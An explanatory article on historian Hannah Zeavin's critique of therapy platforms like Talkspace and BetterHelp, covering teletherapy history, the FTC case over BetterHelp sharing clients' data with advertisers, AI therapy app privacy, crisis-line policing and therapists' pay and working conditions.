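# Hannah Zeavin's criticism of therapy apps and platforms

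## Who Hannah Zeavin is and what she objects to in online therapy

Hannah Zeavin is a historian at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies psychoanalysis, technology and media. Her first book, *The Distance Cure* (2021), is a history of teletherapy. She uses "teletherapy" to mean any therapeutic help that reaches a person from a distance, by letter, telephone, radio, video, text or software. She defends teletherapy but objects to what she calls "corporate teletherapy", which companies sell to individuals, employers or insurers. The best-known sellers are Talkspace and BetterHelp. In interviews and essays between 2020 and 2023, she criticized such companies for what they do with patients' data, for how they treat therapists, and for promising that an app can make up for a shortage of care.

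According to the biography on her website, Zeavin has a doctorate in media, culture and communication from New York University (2018), wrote a second book, *Mother Media* (2025), on parenting in the twentieth century, and is the founding editor of *Parapraxis*, a magazine about psychoanalysis. She has also volunteered in one form of teletherapy, the crisis line. In a 2021 interview for the website Mad in America, she told Emaline Friedman that she had trained for one in the San Francisco Bay Area and volunteered there, on and off, for about six years.

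### The argument of *The Distance Cure*

Zeavin argues that therapy always involves three parties, the "therapeutic triad": the patient, the therapist and a medium that carries communication between them. The medium is obvious in a phone call but easy to miss in the consulting room, where people usually picture only a patient and a therapist. Zeavin holds that some distance has separated the two ever since Freud stopped laying hands on his patients as part of hypnosis and turned to talk. Communication has needed a medium to cross that distance, and speech across a room is one. If she is right, nobody can object to teletherapy simply because it uses a medium, since therapy in a room uses one too.

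People who distrust teletherapy also tend to assume that a distant therapist is less present. Zeavin replied to Friedman that "distance is not the opposite of presence; absence is." A therapist who reads a patient's letter closely and writes back is present despite the distance, while one who never answers is absent. Zeavin calls the closeness that can arise across a distance "distanced intimacy," and she sees it as more than a tolerable substitute for closeness in person. Some patients find it easier to be angry when nobody else is in the room, and others need anonymity before they can speak at all. After the book came out, she described one such patient to Charlie Williams, a researcher on the Solitudes project at Queen Mary University of London. The woman had worked for years with a therapist at an online clinic in the 1990s and then, at the therapist's urging, came in for a session. She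 could not do the work face to face, and the two went straight back to digital treatment.

Zeavin's earliest cases are Freud's own. The best known is "Little Hans", a five-year-old who suddenly became afraid of horses. Danielle Carr writes in *The Long, Tangled History of Teletherapy*, her 2022 review of Zeavin's book for The Nation, that Freud met the boy only once. Otherwise Hans's father sent Freud written reports of what his son said and did, and Freud replied with advice and lines of questioning for the father to try. Zeavin concludes that teletherapy is as old as psychoanalysis itself, though this leaves open whether the treatment was any good.

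The crisis hotline is different because the help came from outside the profession. Bernard Mayes, a gay Anglican priest, set up one of the first American suicide hotlines in San Francisco in 1961, when the city's suicide rate was very high. Psychiatrists still classed homosexuality as a mental disease, so a gay caller had some reason to prefer an anonymous volunteer to a doctor, and the hotline became in effect a ministry to the city's queer residents. Zeavin told Williams that this kind of peer help brought back many people who could not get professional care or did not want it. But she has also traced a line from the early hotlines to present-day suicide hotlines and their ties to policing, "where lethal things do happen", as she told Friedman.

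Hotlines do not charge their callers, and Zeavin thinks this was typical of teletherapy. She told Friedman that it was almost always free or cheap until Covid-19. This is slightly overstated, since Talkspace and BetterHelp were both selling subscriptions well before 2020, but it is a better description of the century before them. It also explains much of her criticism. Most commentators would compare the platforms with a private therapist who charges a high hourly fee, which can make them look like a bargain. Zeavin compares them with volunteers and activists who asked for little or nothing, and by that standard they look like latecomers charging for something people used to give away.

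### How Talkspace and BetterHelp work

Both companies are platforms that recruit clients, match them with therapists and set the terms on which both sides use the app. A new BetterHelp client spends two or three minutes filling in a questionnaire about goals, problems and preferences. The company then proposes a licensed therapist, usually within 48 hours. Client and therapist meet by video, phone or live chat, mostly for 30 to 45 minutes, and can exchange messages between sessions. Clients can switch therapists at no extra cost. BetterHelp tells clients that its therapists cannot make an official diagnosis or prescribe medication, and that people in an urgent crisis should look elsewhere. This last exclusion contrasts sharply with Zeavin's history, which describes teletherapy as "often the emergency room of mental health care".

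In its 2026 Apple App Store listing, BetterHelp quoted $70 to $100 a week for people paying without insurance, billed every four weeks at $280 to $400. The price includes messaging and one live session a week. Clients whose insurance covers the service pay an average of $23 a session.

Talkspace works in much the same way. According to its new owner, Universal Health Services (2026), Talkspace matches members with a therapist within days. Members can then choose live sessions by video, audio or chat, unlimited text messages that the therapist answers later, or both. Talkspace has about 6,000 licensed providers. People can pay for it themselves, but the company now emphasizes access through insurers, employers, schools and government bodies, which more than 200 million people could use.

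Talkspace has changed owners since Zeavin's book appeared in August 2021, when the company was venture-funded and had just listed its shares. Universal Health Services, a hospital chain with more than 380 inpatient behavioral health facilities, completed its purchase of Talkspace on August 17, 2026. It borrowed the $835 million purchase price, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Universal Health Services closes $835M Talkspace acquisition*. Talkspace, which keeps its name, had made a profit of $4.8 million on revenue of $229 million the year before. Steve Filton, the hospital chain's finance chief, expects its facilities to refer patients to Talkspace's therapists as they step down from more intensive care.

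Teladoc, a publicly traded telehealth company, has owned BetterHelp since 2015. BetterHelp grew by serving clients who paid for themselves, but those clients are leaving, and a growing share of its revenue comes from insurance. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $213 million, down 12% from a year earlier, because clients wanted insured sessions faster than it could add therapists, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Teladoc Health trims 2026 revenue forecast amid challenges with BetterHelp insurance shift*. 24/7 Wall St.'s investor page, *Teladoc Health (TDOC) Stock Price, News & Analysis*, puts BetterHelp's insurance revenue for the third quarter at $32.1 million, up from $3.7 million a year earlier but still only about a sixth of its total revenue. Teladoc has also renamed UpLift, another of its mental health platforms, as BetterHelp, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *UpLift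 Virtual Mental Health Rebrands as BetterHelp*.

### Patients, users and employers

Zeavin's general complaint is that these firms are companies first. When Friedman suggested that many practitioners would bristle at the book's account of Talkspace, Zeavin said that she did too, and that "worried" was too soft a word for what she felt. She first objected to the vocabulary, in which the patient becomes a "user" or, perhaps worse, a "consumer". But she conceded that under capitalism people consume therapy anyway. Analysts in private practice also charge their patients, so payment cannot be all that is wrong with Talkspace, and her criticism must also rest on what a platform adds.

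Part of her answer is that employers are a second customer for many of these apps. She said in 2021 that many apps are sold to employers, and that executives justify buying them by calculating that depression costs the United States billions of dollars a year in lost output, so an app that reduced it would be worth having. In her words, the platforms are "constantly collapsing wellness and economic productivity".

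An employee who recovers through therapy seems better off even if her employer paid for it to cut sick days, a point Zeavin does not address in the interview. The employer's motive starts to matter when its interests differ from the patient's. If her job is making her ill and the best thing she could do is leave, a therapist working for her can help her see that. A therapy company that needs her employer to renew its contract has a reason to prefer another outcome, even if no one ever tells the therapist so. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Zeavin's argument here is about incentives and includes no cases.

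The changes of 2026 partly support this objection and partly complicate it. In 2021, Zeavin described Talkspace as an exception that still marketed itself to individuals. It now relies heavily on institutions, so the patient is less often the buyer, which is the shift she feared. But an insurer that covers a session wants cheap treatment rather than productivity. That brings its own dangers, and the objection would need restating to apply to insurers.

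She also worried about the word "wellness". A company that says it sells coaching, companionship or self-care avoids the rules that govern therapy, because it does not claim to provide therapy. This criticism applies less to either platform's core service, where the therapists hold state licenses, than to the products around it. Talkspace's new owner, for example, describes the company's AI program, Tee, as a mental health "guide" and a "supportive companion". Zeavin also said that platforms often fail to deliver the quick access or the suitable therapist they promise, though she called the evidence anecdotal.

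Despite these objections, Zeavin did not oppose online treatment. In 2021 she wrote one of her more favorable essays, about the return to the consulting room, for *Future*, the magazine of the technology investor Andreessen Horowitz. She argued that video and phone sessions had given patients some say over where therapy happens, which therapists used to decide. Patients could keep their homes out of view, skip the commute and see someone they could never have traveled to. Some people came to therapy for the first time because it was remote. Four of the five big insurers had waived the patient's share of the fee in March 2020, but insurers were already withdrawing such help by the time she wrote.

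The essay is consistent with her attacks on Talkspace. Even in an investor's magazine, she said that corporate apps were in some cases not much more affordable than in-person therapy, and she warned that a mass move online could spread existing problems with labor, privacy and confidentiality. She wanted large-scale teletherapy to be free. In a 1918 speech, Freud predicted that psychoanalysts would have to alloy their "pure gold" with copper to treat the general population. Zeavin borrowed the image, writing that activists and volunteers had alloyed the gold with silicon.

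### If presence is not the test, what is?

Carr's review in The Nation is sympathetic, but its central objection is that even if Zeavin has shown that physical presence is the wrong measure of good therapy, something has to replace it. All therapy may pass through a medium, but some of it is still bad, and patients and regulators need to be able to tell which.

Carr illustrates the difficulty with Zeavin's own cases. In the case of Little Hans, a 1963 paper examined the father's transcripts and found that he had prompted the boy's answers, at one point suggesting that Hans had wanted his mother to drop his baby sister in the bath and kill her. Hans distractedly agreed, and Freud, who received the answer by letter, took it as confirmation of his theories. In the radio chapter, the English psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott used the medium to advise mothers raising children alone during the Second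 World War, and decades later Laura Schlessinger used it to preach family values to distressed callers. Carr could not always tell from the book which programs Zeavin would endorse, or why. Hotlines likewise served both Mayes's callers in San Francisco and churches looking for recruits.

The examples raise a practical dilemma. If a state relaxes the qualifications it demands of people who offer care, more care becomes available, some of it from people who understand the patient's community better than a psychiatrist would, but frauds also get in. Tightening the qualifications makes care scarcer and leaves the profession's own faults unchallenged. Carr wants historians to have an opinion about how strict the qualifications should be.

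Zeavin told Williams that the book was "in no way evangelising teletherapy" and that some of the therapies in it did harm, though Carr does not accuse her of promoting teletherapy. Zeavin does not set out a test of good care in the two interviews or the *Future* essay, so the three criteria here are a reconstruction from her passing remarks. The first is results. Carr reports that in the book's coda Zeavin blames many of therapy's problems on our caring more about the setting than about outcomes, and that she faults Talkspace for resting its case on a study of only 57 participants with a vague rating scale. The second is whom the care is for. Zeavin praised services in which communities answered "actual people and their actual needs", which distinguishes Mayes's hotline from one that exists to bring people into a church. Third, she cared about what patients pay, whether anyone oversees the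 service, and how the therapists fare.

This partly answers Carr. It also accounts for Little Hans, if one takes the triad seriously. Freud's distance mattered less than the fact that he saw only what the father chose to write down and couldn't hear how the questions sounded. It is more useful to ask what a therapist can't perceive through a given medium than how much distance it covers.

A volunteer hotline may do well on price and purpose but badly on training, while BetterHelp, owned by a listed telehealth company, may charge an insured patient about $23 a session for a licensed therapist who helps. The reconstructed test does not rank these considerations. If results come first, a profitable company that gets good results counts as a provider of therapy, and criticism of it has to rest on how it handles patients' records and treats its therapists.

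## What platforms do with patients' data

A therapist in a consulting room keeps notes, but a platform can keep every message a client sends, the time she sent it and whatever she wrote on the sign-up form. In *Care as a Tool, Care as a Weapon*, a short 2021 essay for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of artificial intelligence, Zeavin argues that the more a person uses a platform for care, the more data its owner has to mine. She warns that removing names offers no lasting protection, because "deidentification and anonymity are not static states", and someone may later work out whose record it is. Clients often consent without knowing what they have agreed to. Companies also promise access to people who are poor, rural, disabled or subject to racial discrimination. State agencies often already count, monitor and intervene against these same people, sometimes with lethal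 results when police arrive at a crisis.

Most of the essay is about automated care, but its claims about mining, anonymity and consent also apply to platforms with human therapists, because they require only that a company keep patient records. Zeavin gives no example of a therapy company misusing those records, and the evidence that this happens comes from reporters and regulators.

### Where the health privacy law stops

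Federal law protects patients' data less than many clients assume. The main statute, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), limits what health care providers, insurers and the firms that handle records for them may do with information that identifies a patient. Whether it applies depends on who holds the information, not on how sensitive it is. HIPAA covers a therapist who bills insurers electronically, but it may not cover one who takes only private payment, and it generally does not cover a company that sells a self-help app directly to the public. It also stops applying once a company properly removes the details that identify a patient.

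In *Mental Health Apps Aren't All As Private As You May Think* (2021), Consumer Reports warned that HIPAA does not apply to all the information that mental health apps collect. Its researchers examined seven apps, including Talkspace and BetterHelp, and saw apps send Facebook and other companies an ID unique to the user's phone. In a December 2020 letter, Consumer Reports had urged the seven companies to explain how they "de-identify" data that they use for research.

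According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, HIPAA did not cover hundreds of BetterHelp's therapists, and the company did not know which ones it did cover. Yet from 2013 to 2020 BetterHelp displayed a HIPAA seal on its web pages, and its staff told customers that it was "HIPAA certified". The FTC's *BetterHelp, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2023) states that no agency or other outside body had ever reviewed the company's practices. BetterHelp's recent move to accept insurance should bring more of its therapists under HIPAA, because they will bill insurers.

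### From the sign-up form to Facebook

The FTC's case against BetterHelp is the most detailed public account of how a therapy company used its clients' data. *FTC Settles Charges For Use Of Sensitive Data For Advertising*, from the compliance company Clym, reprints the agency's complaint. BetterHelp's questionnaire asked visitors about depression, suicidal thoughts, medication and previous therapy. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp shared the answers about previous therapy with Facebook.

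In 2019, BetterHelp's website immediately prompted visitors to begin a questionnaire, while the link to its privacy policy sat at the bottom of the page in small, faint type. Partway through, the questionnaire said that answers would "stay private between you and your counselor". If a visitor answered that she had been in therapy before, a web beacon, tracking code that BetterHelp had put on its pages, recorded the answer as an "event". It sent the event to Facebook with her email address, IP address or some other identifier, so that Facebook could match it to her account. BetterHelp could then target her with more advertisements and use her answer to improve its advertising. The FTC alleges that the company disclosed earlier therapy in this way for more than 1.5 million people between November 2018 and March 2020.

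The complaint gives no such example for the question about depression. But BetterHelp may have shared that answer in another way. According to the ACLU of Minnesota, the news site Jezebel found that the company was sending intake answers to an analytics firm, along with the user's approximate location.

BetterHelp disguised some of the data it sent to Facebook. It labeled the answer about earlier therapy "AddToWishlist", which would have meant nothing to an outsider. But in July 2018 a junior marketing analyst told the Facebook employee who handled BetterHelp's account what the label meant. BetterHelp had put the analyst, a recent graduate with no previous marketing experience, in charge of most decisions about Facebook advertising. The company also "hashed" email addresses, turning each into a string of letters and numbers. The same address always produces the same string, so Facebook could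 compare BetterHelp's strings with those of its own users. In 2017 and 2018 BetterHelp uploaded more than 7 million addresses, and Facebook matched over 4 million of them to accounts.

Zeavin's claim about anonymity is therefore correct, at least for sign-up data. The recipient could already identify people without breaking a code or combining obscure databases, and BetterHelp knew it.

The other recipients were Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo. Snapchat received the email and IP addresses of about 5.6 million visitors in January 2019. BetterHelp collected email addresses only from people who were signing up for therapy, so each address revealed to the recipient that its owner was seeking treatment.

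BetterHelp also ran Pride Counseling, a service for LGBTQ clients, and promised those who signed up that it would never share their email addresses with anyone. The FTC alleges that it disclosed such addresses to advertising companies. It also used information from about 600,000 Pride Counseling visitors and clients to target advertisements at people with similar traits. These visitors and clients had said that their LGBTQ identity was contributing to their mental health concerns. This comes close to Zeavin's point about access, because the company offered LGBTQ people their own way into care and then used information about their identity for advertising.

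### The settlement and BetterHelp's reply

The FTC announced a settlement with BetterHelp in March 2023 and finalized it that July. BetterHelp had to pay $7.8 million, about 1% of its 2021 revenue, in partial refunds to people who had paid for its services between August 2017 and December 2020. That would be less than $9 for each of the roughly 917,000 American users it added from 2018 to 2020, who had paid $60 to $90 a week.

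More importantly, the order bars BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising and from sharing personal data to target former visitors with ads. The company must get express consent before disclosing personal information to most outside parties for any other purpose, and must ask companies that received data without consent to delete it. An independent assessor must check its privacy program every two years for 20 years. The FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each violation.

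BetterHelp settled without admitting wrongdoing. It said it had used "limited, encrypted information" to make its advertising more effective, and that this was "industry-standard practice" among large health providers. It also said it had never shared members' names or clinical data from therapy sessions with advertisers, and that no third party had ever paid it for information about a member.

The FTC's case could stand even if all of that is true. Facebook could identify users by their email addresses without having their names, and BetterHelp gained new customers from the data even if Facebook paid it nothing. If the defense that everyone does it is correct, Zeavin's criticism is stronger, because the problem extends well beyond one careless company. BetterHelp's denials also count against it. According to the complaint, when users asked about press reports of the sharing in 2020, the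 company gave its customer service staff false scripted answers.

Zeavin's claim about consent is hard to dispute here, since people cannot give informed consent to something the company has told them it does not do. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mental health apps may put your privacy at risk* (2023), Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found that both BetterHelp and Talkspace pushed people into questionnaires before asking for consent or showing a privacy policy, and then used the information for advertising.

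The FTC relied on its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices because it does not enforce HIPAA. Six of its eight charges against BetterHelp concerned what the company had told its clients or kept from them. A company that promised less would have given the agency fewer grounds for charges, but the other two, for unfairly failing to protect the data and to obtain consent, did not depend on a broken promise.

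### What clients say in therapy

The FTC's complaint did not allege that BetterHelp gave advertisers the content of therapy sessions, so it does not contradict the company's denial on that point. Jezebel found that BetterHelp shared when clients used the app and how long their sessions lasted, which reveals something about their treatment but not what anyone said. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Talkspace told Consumer Reports that its advertising uses only information about people from before they start therapy.

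The evidence that a platform has used the conversations themselves is about internal use at Talkspace. *At Talkspace, Start-Up Culture Collides With Mental Health Concerns*, an August 2020 New York Times investigation by Hill and Krolik, cited former employees and therapists who said the company routinely reviewed individual users' anonymized conversations and "mined" them for insights. According to Big Think, Talkspace's data scientists also gave the marketing staff common phrases from clients' transcripts. Clients could not delete their transcripts because the company treated them as medical records.

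Talkspace denied mining transcripts for marketing. According to Salon (2020), the company said it used only data stripped of identifying details, and only for quality control. It also complained that the Times had left out many of its answers. The accusation rests on what former employees remembered, and no regulator has examined it. That makes it weaker than the case against BetterHelp, whose conduct the FTC examined.

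One episode shows how easily anonymity can fail inside a company. Ricardo Lori, a devoted Talkspace client, took a job in its customer support department. The company re-enacted a client's therapy, and word got around that the client was Lori. Afterwards a member of the marketing department asked him whether he was all right, and the chief executive later thanked him in the elevator.

Even perfect anonymity would answer only part of the objection, because a client may reasonably expect that a marketing team will not study what she tells her therapist, with or without her name. A phrase that hundreds of clients use identifies none of them, but studying it would still go against that expectation. Zeavin made this distinction in a 2023 podcast from the DAIR Institute, an AI research group, saying that organizations that automate mental health care tend to follow the ethics of data handling and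 forget the stricter ethics of treatment.

Her main example was Crisis Text Line, a charity that offers free support by text message. It had given data from its conversations to Loris AI, a for-profit spin-off that made customer service software, and for a time one person ran both. According to The Hedgehog Review (2022), Crisis Text Line maintained that the data was anonymized and that sharing it helped the charity provide its services. It ended the arrangement after a request from the Federal Communications Commission, according to Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything*. The researcher danah boyd, a founding board member, wrote in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) that she too would have been outraged if she hadn't known the context.

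Zeavin judges the platforms against free services, but the best-documented case of a service sharing distressed people's conversations with a commercial company involves a free one, which complicates her larger argument. She would answer that its founder called it a tech startup and ran it like one. That is fair, but it means that charging nothing does not guarantee confidentiality.

### AI therapy apps

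On the same podcast, Zeavin applied the argument to chatbots. Early hotlines protected callers by hiding their faces and names. But everything a user tells a chatbot becomes data that may later identify them, even though a chatbot seems to protect users more than a hotline did, since no human is listening and they can say anything.

KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* (2026) quotes an Arizona man who says he shares more secrets with chatbots than with his therapist. KFF's reporters found about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store in March 2026. Several were listed as neither tracking identifiable data nor sharing it with advertisers, but the privacy policies on the companies' websites contradicted those listings. Two companies said their policies were wrong and promised to correct them. The founder of one app, Wellness AI, said an investor had advised him not to rule out advertising,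 because the data was "the most valuable thing about having an app like this".

The reporters compared two sets of statements that contradicted each other, but did not trace where the data went. Their findings support Zeavin's criticism about consent, because a user who reads a false label cannot know what she is accepting. They do not show that these apps have exposed anyone's data.

Years of text therapy have left Talkspace with a large written record of people describing their troubles and therapists responding, which a developer would want for training an AI program like the company's own, Tee. The BetterHelp order would not prevent this, because it binds only BetterHelp. Its bans on sharing also apply only to outside parties, so it leaves a company largely free to train a program on its own clients' messages if it is honest about doing so. HIPAA would not prevent it either once the company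 had removed the identifying details. Zeavin's point about the growing store of data applies most directly here, because each additional message could help build a product the client never asked for.

### When the data leads to the police

Zeavin's warning about the state comes mainly from her work on crisis lines, which she presented in "The Third Choice" (2020) and in a 2022 Slate article with Yana Calou of Trans Lifeline, a hotline for transgender people that refuses to send police. She explained the history in Committable's *Precisely No* (2022). In the early 1950s, Chad Varah, a London vicar, founded what she considers the first suicide hotline. The parishioners he sent to psychiatrists never went, and they could hardly call the police, because attempted suicide was a crime. A hotline gave them a third choice. Callers' anonymity was partly technical and partly the hotlines' decision.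 Zeavin says police could trace calls by hand along the wires, but the hotlines refused to allow it.

She believes that American hotlines have reversed that decision. Many lines will send police if a counselor thinks a caller may die, and Zeavin told the DAIR Institute that a dropped call could be enough to send officers to the caller's door. She argued in *Precisely No* that police intervention and forced hospitalization may save someone today but raise the risk of suicide later, though she named no particular study.

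The national line, 988, describes a narrower practice, saying that it must act to protect people who have already acted on suicidal thoughts or are at imminent risk (988 Lifeline, 2024). This is a serious reply, since a caller who has taken an overdose may need an ambulance whether or not she wants one. The disagreement is partly about how many lives these visits save and how many people they injure or frighten away from calling.

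Zeavin overstated one point when she said in June 2023 that the 988 crisis line located callers down to their address. At about that time, The Markup described automatic location as a proposal still under discussion at the FCC. In 2024, the agency proposed "georouting", which sends a call to a nearby crisis center without pinpointing the caller. The privacy group EPIC said it could not support this if it were a step toward locating people without their consent, but acknowledged that the FCC understood the objections to doing so.

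Zeavin's claim about the state is still a prediction for Talkspace and BetterHelp. Their clients' data is known to have reached advertisers, technology companies and the platforms' own staff, but neither the FTC nor the Times described a case in which it reached the police. A court order would be enough to give the police a client's transcript, and a client who cannot delete hers has no way to prepare for that.

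## What platform work does to therapists

Zeavin made her argument about therapists' labor in a Guardian column of August 3, 2021, which MindSite News' *Can Virtual Therapy Meet Our Need for Intimacy?* (2022) called "bracing". She argues that platforms turn care into gig work, which contractors get through an app and are paid for per client or per task. Therapists also have to answer on-demand messages on top of their sessions. In her view, they earn less than they would in private practice, yet patients do not get the saving.

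In her interview with Friedman that year, she called this the "Uberization of the mental health profession". She said she cares about patients first, but also about therapists' labor. Platforms promise patients a high level of care at a lower price. Zeavin argues that if they keep that promise, therapists bear much of the cost.

### Low pay before the apps

Zeavin thinks therapists' problems began before apps. Her January 2022 essay for the magazine Dissent, *Therapy With a Human Face*, presents the feminization of therapy as crucial to understanding how it became "both devalued and out of reach". She uses "feminization" to mean that the workforce went from mostly male to mostly female while therapy lost pay and status. She told Friedman that the growing share of women among therapists and psychoanalysts is part of the story of Uberization, and that technological and clerical work was becoming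 more masculine as therapy became less so.

Devaluing therapists' work through low pay can help put therapy out of reach of the people who most need it. *An Approximation of Freedom* (Huber, Pierce and Lindtner, 2022) describes one way this can happen. New therapists usually start in community clinics, where the pay is low and the clients have the most serious problems. Those who can afford to leave set up in private practice, and many of them choose easier clients who can pay without insurance.

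About 80% of American therapists are women, a reversal that Psychotherapy Networker's *Taking the Podium* (2022) dates to the past 50 years. To explain how this shift affected the work, Huber and colleagues draw on the sociologist Ilene Philipson's *On the Shoulders of Women* (1993), which long predates the platforms. Philipson described how private insurers had begun to decide which patients a therapist could see, for how long and with what treatment. Therapists were also moving from Freudian interpretation toward empathetic listening, which people tend to see as natural to women and therefore value less. Mental health workers with a master's degree earn a median of about $50,000 a year, compared with $68,000 across all occupations at that level.

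None of this proves that pay fell because women entered the profession. Pay may have fallen first and men then gone elsewhere, and insurers also tightened their control over other medical workers. But Zeavin's argument about platforms depends only on the order of events, which she gets right.

### Why Zeavin resists the word "deskilling"

Philipson called part of this change deskilling. The term usually means that employers break skilled work into pieces that need less training or judgment, and pay less for them. When Zeavin mentioned "de-skilling" to Friedman, she added, "I push back against that", although the term seems to fit her history, in which the helper is first Freud, later a hotline volunteer and eventually a computer program.

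She did not explain why in the interview, though her other work suggests a reason. The word implies that help from someone with less training is worse, and the people she most admires in *The Distance Cure* are volunteers. Using it also means accepting the old ranking of interpreting a patient as skilled work and listening to her as unskilled. Zeavin can describe therapy passing to people with less formal expertise without treating that as a decline.

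The word also fits the platforms' therapists poorly. They hold the same licenses as therapists elsewhere, which require at least a two-year master's degree and thousands of hours of clinical work. Goldkind, Pohl and Wolf, in *Digital Discontents* (2023), found that text therapy required therapists to learn new skills. They had to convey warmth without a face or voice, and to judge a client's state from her grammar and how often she wrote. They taught themselves these skills in their own time. On this evidence, the work takes as much skill as before, and the company doesn't pay for some of that work.

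In *Doing the Work*, a 2024 report for the research institute Data & Society, several therapists told Garofalo that platforms were diluting therapy into check-ins, coaching or something like friendship. One worried that clients who had known only this version would mistake it for real therapy.

### What therapists told researchers

Three studies are the main evidence on what platform work is like for therapists. Huber and colleagues held video interviews between February and October 2020 with 25 licensed American therapists, 23 of whom were working for platforms at the time. They recruited the therapists through LinkedIn, Facebook groups and personal referrals. Goldkind and colleagues sent postcards to 750 social workers listed on the websites of two platforms that sell directly to consumers, and 21 completed an hour-long telephone interview. Garofalo spoke to 51 professionals, mostly in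 small groups. She gives the number with platform experience as 28 in one place and 36 in another.

Such samples can show what happens to some therapists but not how often it happens. Fewer than 3% of the social workers who got a postcard gave an interview, and those with a grievance may have been the most willing to talk. The studies are also not fully independent of Zeavin, since Goldkind and colleagues cite her book repeatedly and Garofalo thanks her for guidance. So their general agreement with her is weaker evidence than the details therapists gave about hours and money.

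Those details mostly support her claim about messaging. One social worker told Goldkind and colleagues that she was paid the same amount each week for a client however many times she replied. Some clients sent several pages at once, and others wrote all day and complained that they hadn't heard back. A therapist in Garofalo's study said her platform allowed days off but emailed her throughout the weekend about each client she had not answered within 24 hours. According to a therapist in Huber and colleagues' study, Talkspace let clients set a deadline for his reply by pressing a button, and docked his pay if he missed it. BetterHelp had an "urgent" button but did not dock pay.

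Therapists can protect themselves to some extent because they are trained to set boundaries with clients. The man with the Talkspace deadlines taught his clients not to press the button. Others told clients what hours they read messages, or that they did not use messaging at all. A few liked messaging. One of Garofalo's interviewees was happy to answer clients at three in the morning if she was awake, and some of the social workers earned more when their platform began to pay by the word.

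Scheduling caused as much friction as messaging. A counselor who often had up to 30 clients booked for the week told Garofalo that her platform kept urging her to open ten more slots. Clients could also leave with a click. In private practice a therapist can charge for a missed session, but one platform paid as little as $10 for a cancellation. Switching easily helps a client with a bad match, but the therapist loses income she was counting on. Several therapists also thought that clients who vanished missed the chance to practice ending a relationship openly, which is part of therapy.

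Therapists do some unpaid work because of problems in their clients' lives. One therapist described writing letters to courts and finding help for clients with addictions, none of which she could bill for. Platforms try to screen out people with such needs, but clients may develop them later. Staff at community clinics do much of the same unpaid work.

Huber and colleagues expected therapists to complain about surveillance by software and wrote many questions about it. They changed the questions after the early interviews because therapists hardly mentioned ratings and found the record-keeping no stricter than an insurer's. Garofalo's interviewees, speaking a few years later, said much more about "the algorithm" that filled or emptied their calendars. The companies may have tightened their control in between, or the two groups of therapists may have worked for different platforms.

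Most of the therapists in Garofalo's study had come to like working by video, including some who had long distrusted it, but they objected to the terms on which platforms organized the work. Their view closely matches that of Zeavin, who defends teletherapy and attacks the companies.

### A week on the pay ladder

Joan, Garofalo's pseudonym for a counselor with decades of experience, explained how her platform paid for live sessions. Her rate started at $30 an hour each Monday and rose by $5 after every five hours, up to $70. The table applies these rates to weeks of different lengths.

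| Hours in the week | Pay for the week | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $150 | $30.00 |
| 10 | $325 | $32.50 |
| 20 | $750 | $37.50 |
| 40 | $1,900 | $47.50 |

A therapist who works 40 hours a week still doesn't reach the $70 rate. Her second 20 hours bring in $1,150, about 50% more than her first 20, so the scheme strongly rewards a long week. It pays the lowest rates to therapists who want only a few hours in the evening, although platforms recruit therapists by promising that flexibility. Joan couldn't fully control how many clients she got, so she couldn't be sure which pay rate she would reach. She also kept a handwritten count of the words she sent to clients because she didn't trust the company to count them correctly.

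Pay differs greatly between companies. According to Huber and colleagues, BetterHelp and Talkspace typically paid therapists about $25 an hour in 2020. Platforms that sold mainly to employers and insurers paid about $55 to $100 or more.

The lower figure allows a rough check of Zeavin's claim that patients do not get the saving. BetterHelp charged clients $60 to $90 a week at about that time. A therapist who spent one hour a week on a client, including messages, received $25 of that, and the other $35 to $65 went to the company's advertising, software, staff and profit. A private session costs $70 to $200, according to Garofalo. Suppose a client moves from a private therapist who charges $100 a week to a platform that charges $75. The client saves $25, while the amount that goes to a therapist falls from $100 to $25, though the private therapist had to pay for rent and billing out of the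 $100. So Zeavin overstates her case if she means that patients save nothing, but on these figures they save much less than therapists lose.

### Why therapists sign up

Most of the therapists Huber and colleagues interviewed were comparing the platform with a community clinic, which may help explain why licensed professionals accept such poor pay. One had left a clinic where she had little supervision and 75 clients, all from homeless families with trauma. Another said that her employer would fill any gap in her day with a client and still expect the notes within 48 hours. A salary of $50,000 comes to about $24 an hour over a full-time year. A platform that pays $25 for seeing calmer clients from home can look attractive in comparison, even though a contractor gets no paid leave or employer's health insurance.

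Private practice pays better but is hard to start. A therapist has to find clients, rent a room, handle the billing and perhaps wait months for an insurer to accept her. A platform removes nearly all of this work. "They just come, and I have clients," one woman told Garofalo. Another therapist, in Huber and colleagues' study, used BetterHelp and Talkspace as a "cushion" while she built her own practice. Therapists married to soldiers could keep working when the family moved, and mothers could fit sessions around their children, though this was not always easy. One nursed her baby out of view of the camera. Another saw clients from eight to eleven at night, when her children would not interrupt.

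Huber and colleagues call platform work a "stopgap", a term they take from the sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom. Platform work gives a therapist some relief from bad conditions but leaves those conditions in place, then subjects her to a version of them. They suggest it may also delay reform, because exhausted clinic staff find their own way out instead of forcing the clinics to change.

The idea is a good explanation of why people can resent a platform and still be glad of it. Its claim about delaying reform is much more speculative. By that standard, any tolerable job outside the clinics is a stopgap, as Huber and colleagues accept for private practice. Clinics that lose staff might just as easily have to raise wages to keep the rest. Interviews with people who have left cannot show which happens.

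### Cotton's charge of deliberate exploitation

Elizabeth Cotton, a sociologist and trade unionist at the University of Leicester who has worked as a therapist in Britain's National Health Service, goes further than Zeavin. In her book *UberTherapy* (2025), she argues that the platforms' business model sets therapists and patients up to fail because companies sell a quick recovery that the service cannot deliver. When treatment fails, the patient blames the therapist or herself. In *Algorithmic Defenses Against Thinking*, her February 2026 summary of the book, Cotton calls this shaming "a deliberate attempt to silence us". She also says that the model relies on "attrition by design", meaning it works commercially because many people give up.

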